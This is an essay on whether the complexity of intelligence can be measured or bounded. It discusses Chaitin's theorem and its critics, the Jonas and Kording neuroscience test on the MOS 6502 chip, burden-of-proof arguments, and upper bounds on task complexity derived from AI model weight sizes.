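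How strongly a failure to compress a string suggests that it is complex depends on where the string came from. A compression program would not make the digits of pi nearly as short as a program that generates them. We can be confident that a long record of coin tosses has no short description because we know that the tosses are random. An adult's memories include many accidental details, such as names, addresses and who said what at a wedding, so it would be very surprising if a complete description of one adult's mind fitted into a few kilobytes. But people with entirely different memories can be equally intelligent, so we have much better reason to be agnostic about the minimum complexity that intelligence requires than about the complexity of everything in one person's head.

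The theorem also sets no limit on how long a program can run, and a program that has to answer within seconds may need much more code. With a time limit, running every program up to a given length for the permitted time would settle the matter in principle. This is impractical because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a sceptic can conjecture that an intelligent program would take an astronomical amount of resources to run or to write, but that there is little prospect of a proof "for the foreseeable future".

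Chaitin and others have sometimes drawn larger conclusions from the theorem. Chaitin compared it to being unable to derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. According to *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023), the philosopher Panu Raatikainen objected that this confuses the complexity of a statement with the complexity it describes. The theorem limits only proofs that something is complex. A few simple axioms are still enough to prove that x = x for any string x, including one far more complex than the axioms.

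It therefore gives no support to the idea that a mind cannot understand anything as complex as itself. *Emotional control* (2011) calls this the "complexity conundrum" and suggests that it might explain why neuroscience and AI had found so few general principles, but admits that the idea is "handwaving". Even if it were true, people can build things without understanding them, and can understand a good deal about something without being able to reproduce every detail. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* similarly criticises Chaitin for being too strict about what counts as a scientific description. Nobody can list a million coin tosses briefly, but a gambler only needs to know that the coin is fair.

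Chaitin did not always follow the lesson of his own theorem. At the end of the 1974 paper, he wrote that computers could not yet analyse scenes or use language as people do because "the programs would be too long". He cited Chandrasekaran and Reeker but gave no evidence of how long the programs would be. If he meant too long for people to write, he was describing what Papert had called a people barrier or an economic barrier, and he may well have been right. Programmers got past that barrier by training networks instead of writing the long part of the program themselves.

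### A neuroscientist's view of a microprocessor

If mathematics cannot show how complex intelligence is, perhaps studying the brain can. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) tested their field's methods on the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers fully understand. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulation could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", and recorded the simulated chip's activity as it started each one.

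They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games still started, much as neuroscientists learn about brain regions from what people can no longer do after an injury. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add two numbers, but the usual reasoning about injuries would label them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" or "*Space Invaders* transistors".

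Other methods were no better at revealing how the chip works:

- Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- The average activity of whole areas had rhythms like those of brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical method for finding which areas influence which others got some connections right and missed others.
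- A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording knew what these signals meant only because they already understood the chip.

A student of electrical engineering can explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. None of the analyses produced this explanation, though Jonas and Kording had perfect data and could run any experiment they liked. They concluded that more data about the brain may not be enough to understand it.

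They also described the weaknesses of the comparison. Brains evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and brain areas may be more specialised. Starting a game also uses many functions at once, so experiments that isolated one function, such as addition, might have revealed more. Neuroscientists do sometimes work out what a circuit does, such as the ring of neurons that serves as a fly's compass. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust these methods when researchers have no idea what a circuit is for, but it does not show that nobody can understand a brain. Biologists have still taken the warning seriously, and *A dynamical perspective* suggests that research on how genes regulate each other may have a similar problem.

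The chip also shows that we can put an upper limit on how complex something is without knowing how it works. Each of its 3,510 transistors has three terminals, which makes 10,530 in all. There can be no more wires than terminals, so 14 bits per terminal are enough to record which wire it connects to. The whole wiring list therefore takes at most about 18,000 bytes. Someone who understood nothing about computers could calculate this from the map. The simulation produced about 1.5 billion bytes of data every second, so judging the chip's complexity by the volume of its activity would have led to an enormous overestimate.

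Nobody has a map of a human brain that would allow the same calculation. Even with one, the result would be an upper bound on that brain's complexity, and most of that complexity might have nothing to do with intelligence. Jonas and Kording point out that if the brain is simple, someone may guess how it works and confirm the guess by experiment, but if it isn't, guessing may never succeed. We can't tell which is true from the fact that nobody has succeeded so far.

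### Does ignorance favour either side?

We don't know how much of the brain's complexity intelligence needs, so we can't judge how close AI is to human intelligence by comparing its size or computation with the brain's. Kimi K3 has at most one thirty-sixth as many weights as a brain has synapses, but this doesn't show that AI is less than 3 per cent of the way there. Nor have machines necessarily arrived because training Grok 4 probably took more computation than a brain does in 30 years. Like Kelly and Selfridge's pioneers, who could not say they were halfway across a continent of unknown width, we can't say how far AI has come, or that human intelligence is too complex for it to approximate.

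Because we do not know how complex intelligence is, we cannot conclude that it is too complex for current AI systems to approximate, or argue from its complexity that they are close to approximating it. This does not make the two claims equally likely, and either can be argued for on other grounds. For example, someone may predict that machines will soon do a certain job because they have been getting steadily better at similar jobs. This evidence can be strong or weak, and relying on it risks the first-step fallacy, but it does not require knowing how complex the job is. A critic can also argue from repeated failure without measuring complexity, but only to conclude that current methods do not work.

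Agnosticism about complexity also does little to settle what anyone should do. Chandrasekaran and Reeker described theirs as "one of belief, not of action". A researcher who doesn't know whether an intelligent machine can be built may still think it worth trying, and a government may prepare for one without being sure it will ever exist.

### Who has to prove what?

Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that nobody has produced an argument against AI that experts generally accept, in the way they accept Turing's proof about the halting problem. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. This is a fair reply to people who say AI is impossible, since they should be able to show why. But the lack of a disproof is not evidence that AI will succeed. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, yet for centuries nobody could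 prove it.

In their 1972 report, Chandrasekaran and Reeker noticed that the two sides differ in what evidence could settle the matter. If your best friend turned out to be a machine, your doubts about thinking machines would probably vanish. It is much harder to imagine an observation proving that no such machine could ever exist, since a better machine might always come along. Evidence in favour must still go beyond a superficial likeness. In their dialogue, a True Believer takes some people's anger at the chatbot ELIZA as a sign that it had captured something of human language, and the Agnostic replies that people also get angry with a candy machine that keeps their candy.

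The claim that intelligence is too complex for *current* AI systems is different, because there is a limited number of them and people can test them. Even if they all fail at a task, critics still have to show that complexity is the reason. Van Rooij and colleagues offered their theorem as a reliable lower bound on the real-world difficulty of learning to behave like a person. Guerzhoy replied that they had made the problem easier than real life in some ways but had not ruled out making it harder in others, so the theorem did not establish a lower bound.

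Anyone who makes a claim about how complex intelligence is, whether critic or optimist, therefore has to support it with evidence. Someone who says only that nobody knows has less to prove, but can still be wrong if the evidence is better than they think.

### What a working system can show

If a ladder reaches a window, you know that the window is no higher than the ladder, even if you have measured neither. A working AI system provides the same kind of information about a task. Let K(task) be the length of the shortest program that does the task as well as people do. If a system does it that well, and its weights take up N bits, then

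K(task) ≤ N + size of the code + size of any special instructions + a constant

LLaMa-3.1-405B passed Turing's test, and anyone can download its weights. For this model, N is about 6.5 trillion bits. A generous estimate for the code that runs it is 10,000 lines of 50 characters. At 8 bits per character, this adds 4 million bits, less than a millionth of the total. The instructions describing the sort of person to imitate add even less. So a program of about 6.5 trillion bits, or 810 billion bytes, is enough to pass for a person in a five-minute typed conversation.

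The weights give a smaller upper bound than a description of the training would. The learning algorithm is short, but the description would also have to include the training text. At one bit per letter, the model's roughly 11 trillion words of training text hold about 55 trillion bits, more than eight times as much as the weights.

The calculation already includes whatever the model learned from human writing and can still use, because all of that is in its weights. For a system that looks things up on the web while it works, the calculation would also have to include the pages it consults.

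The argument from complexity fails for this one task because a system of 6.5 trillion bits does it, so the task needs no more than that. Showing this doesn't require defining intelligence or calculating a description length. The true minimum may be far lower. Researchers could look for it by training smaller and smaller models until the ability disappeared, but a model's failure might only mean that training hadn't found the right weights.

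Bounds for separate tasks can be added. If one system matches people at conversation and another at chess, then a program that contains both, with a short routine to choose between them, matches people at both. But the total may soon become too large to be informative. A thousand systems of LLaMa's size would take up about 6.5 quadrillion bits, which is more than Carlsmith's highest estimate of what the brain's synapses store. A single system of that size that did all thousand tasks would give a bound a thousand times smaller, which is one reason general systems are more informative than collections of specialised ones.

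No such total covers all of intelligence, because people can also learn to do things that no one has listed. A model's success in a five-minute chat sets no upper limit on how complex a program would have to be to raise a child or learn a trade that does not exist yet.
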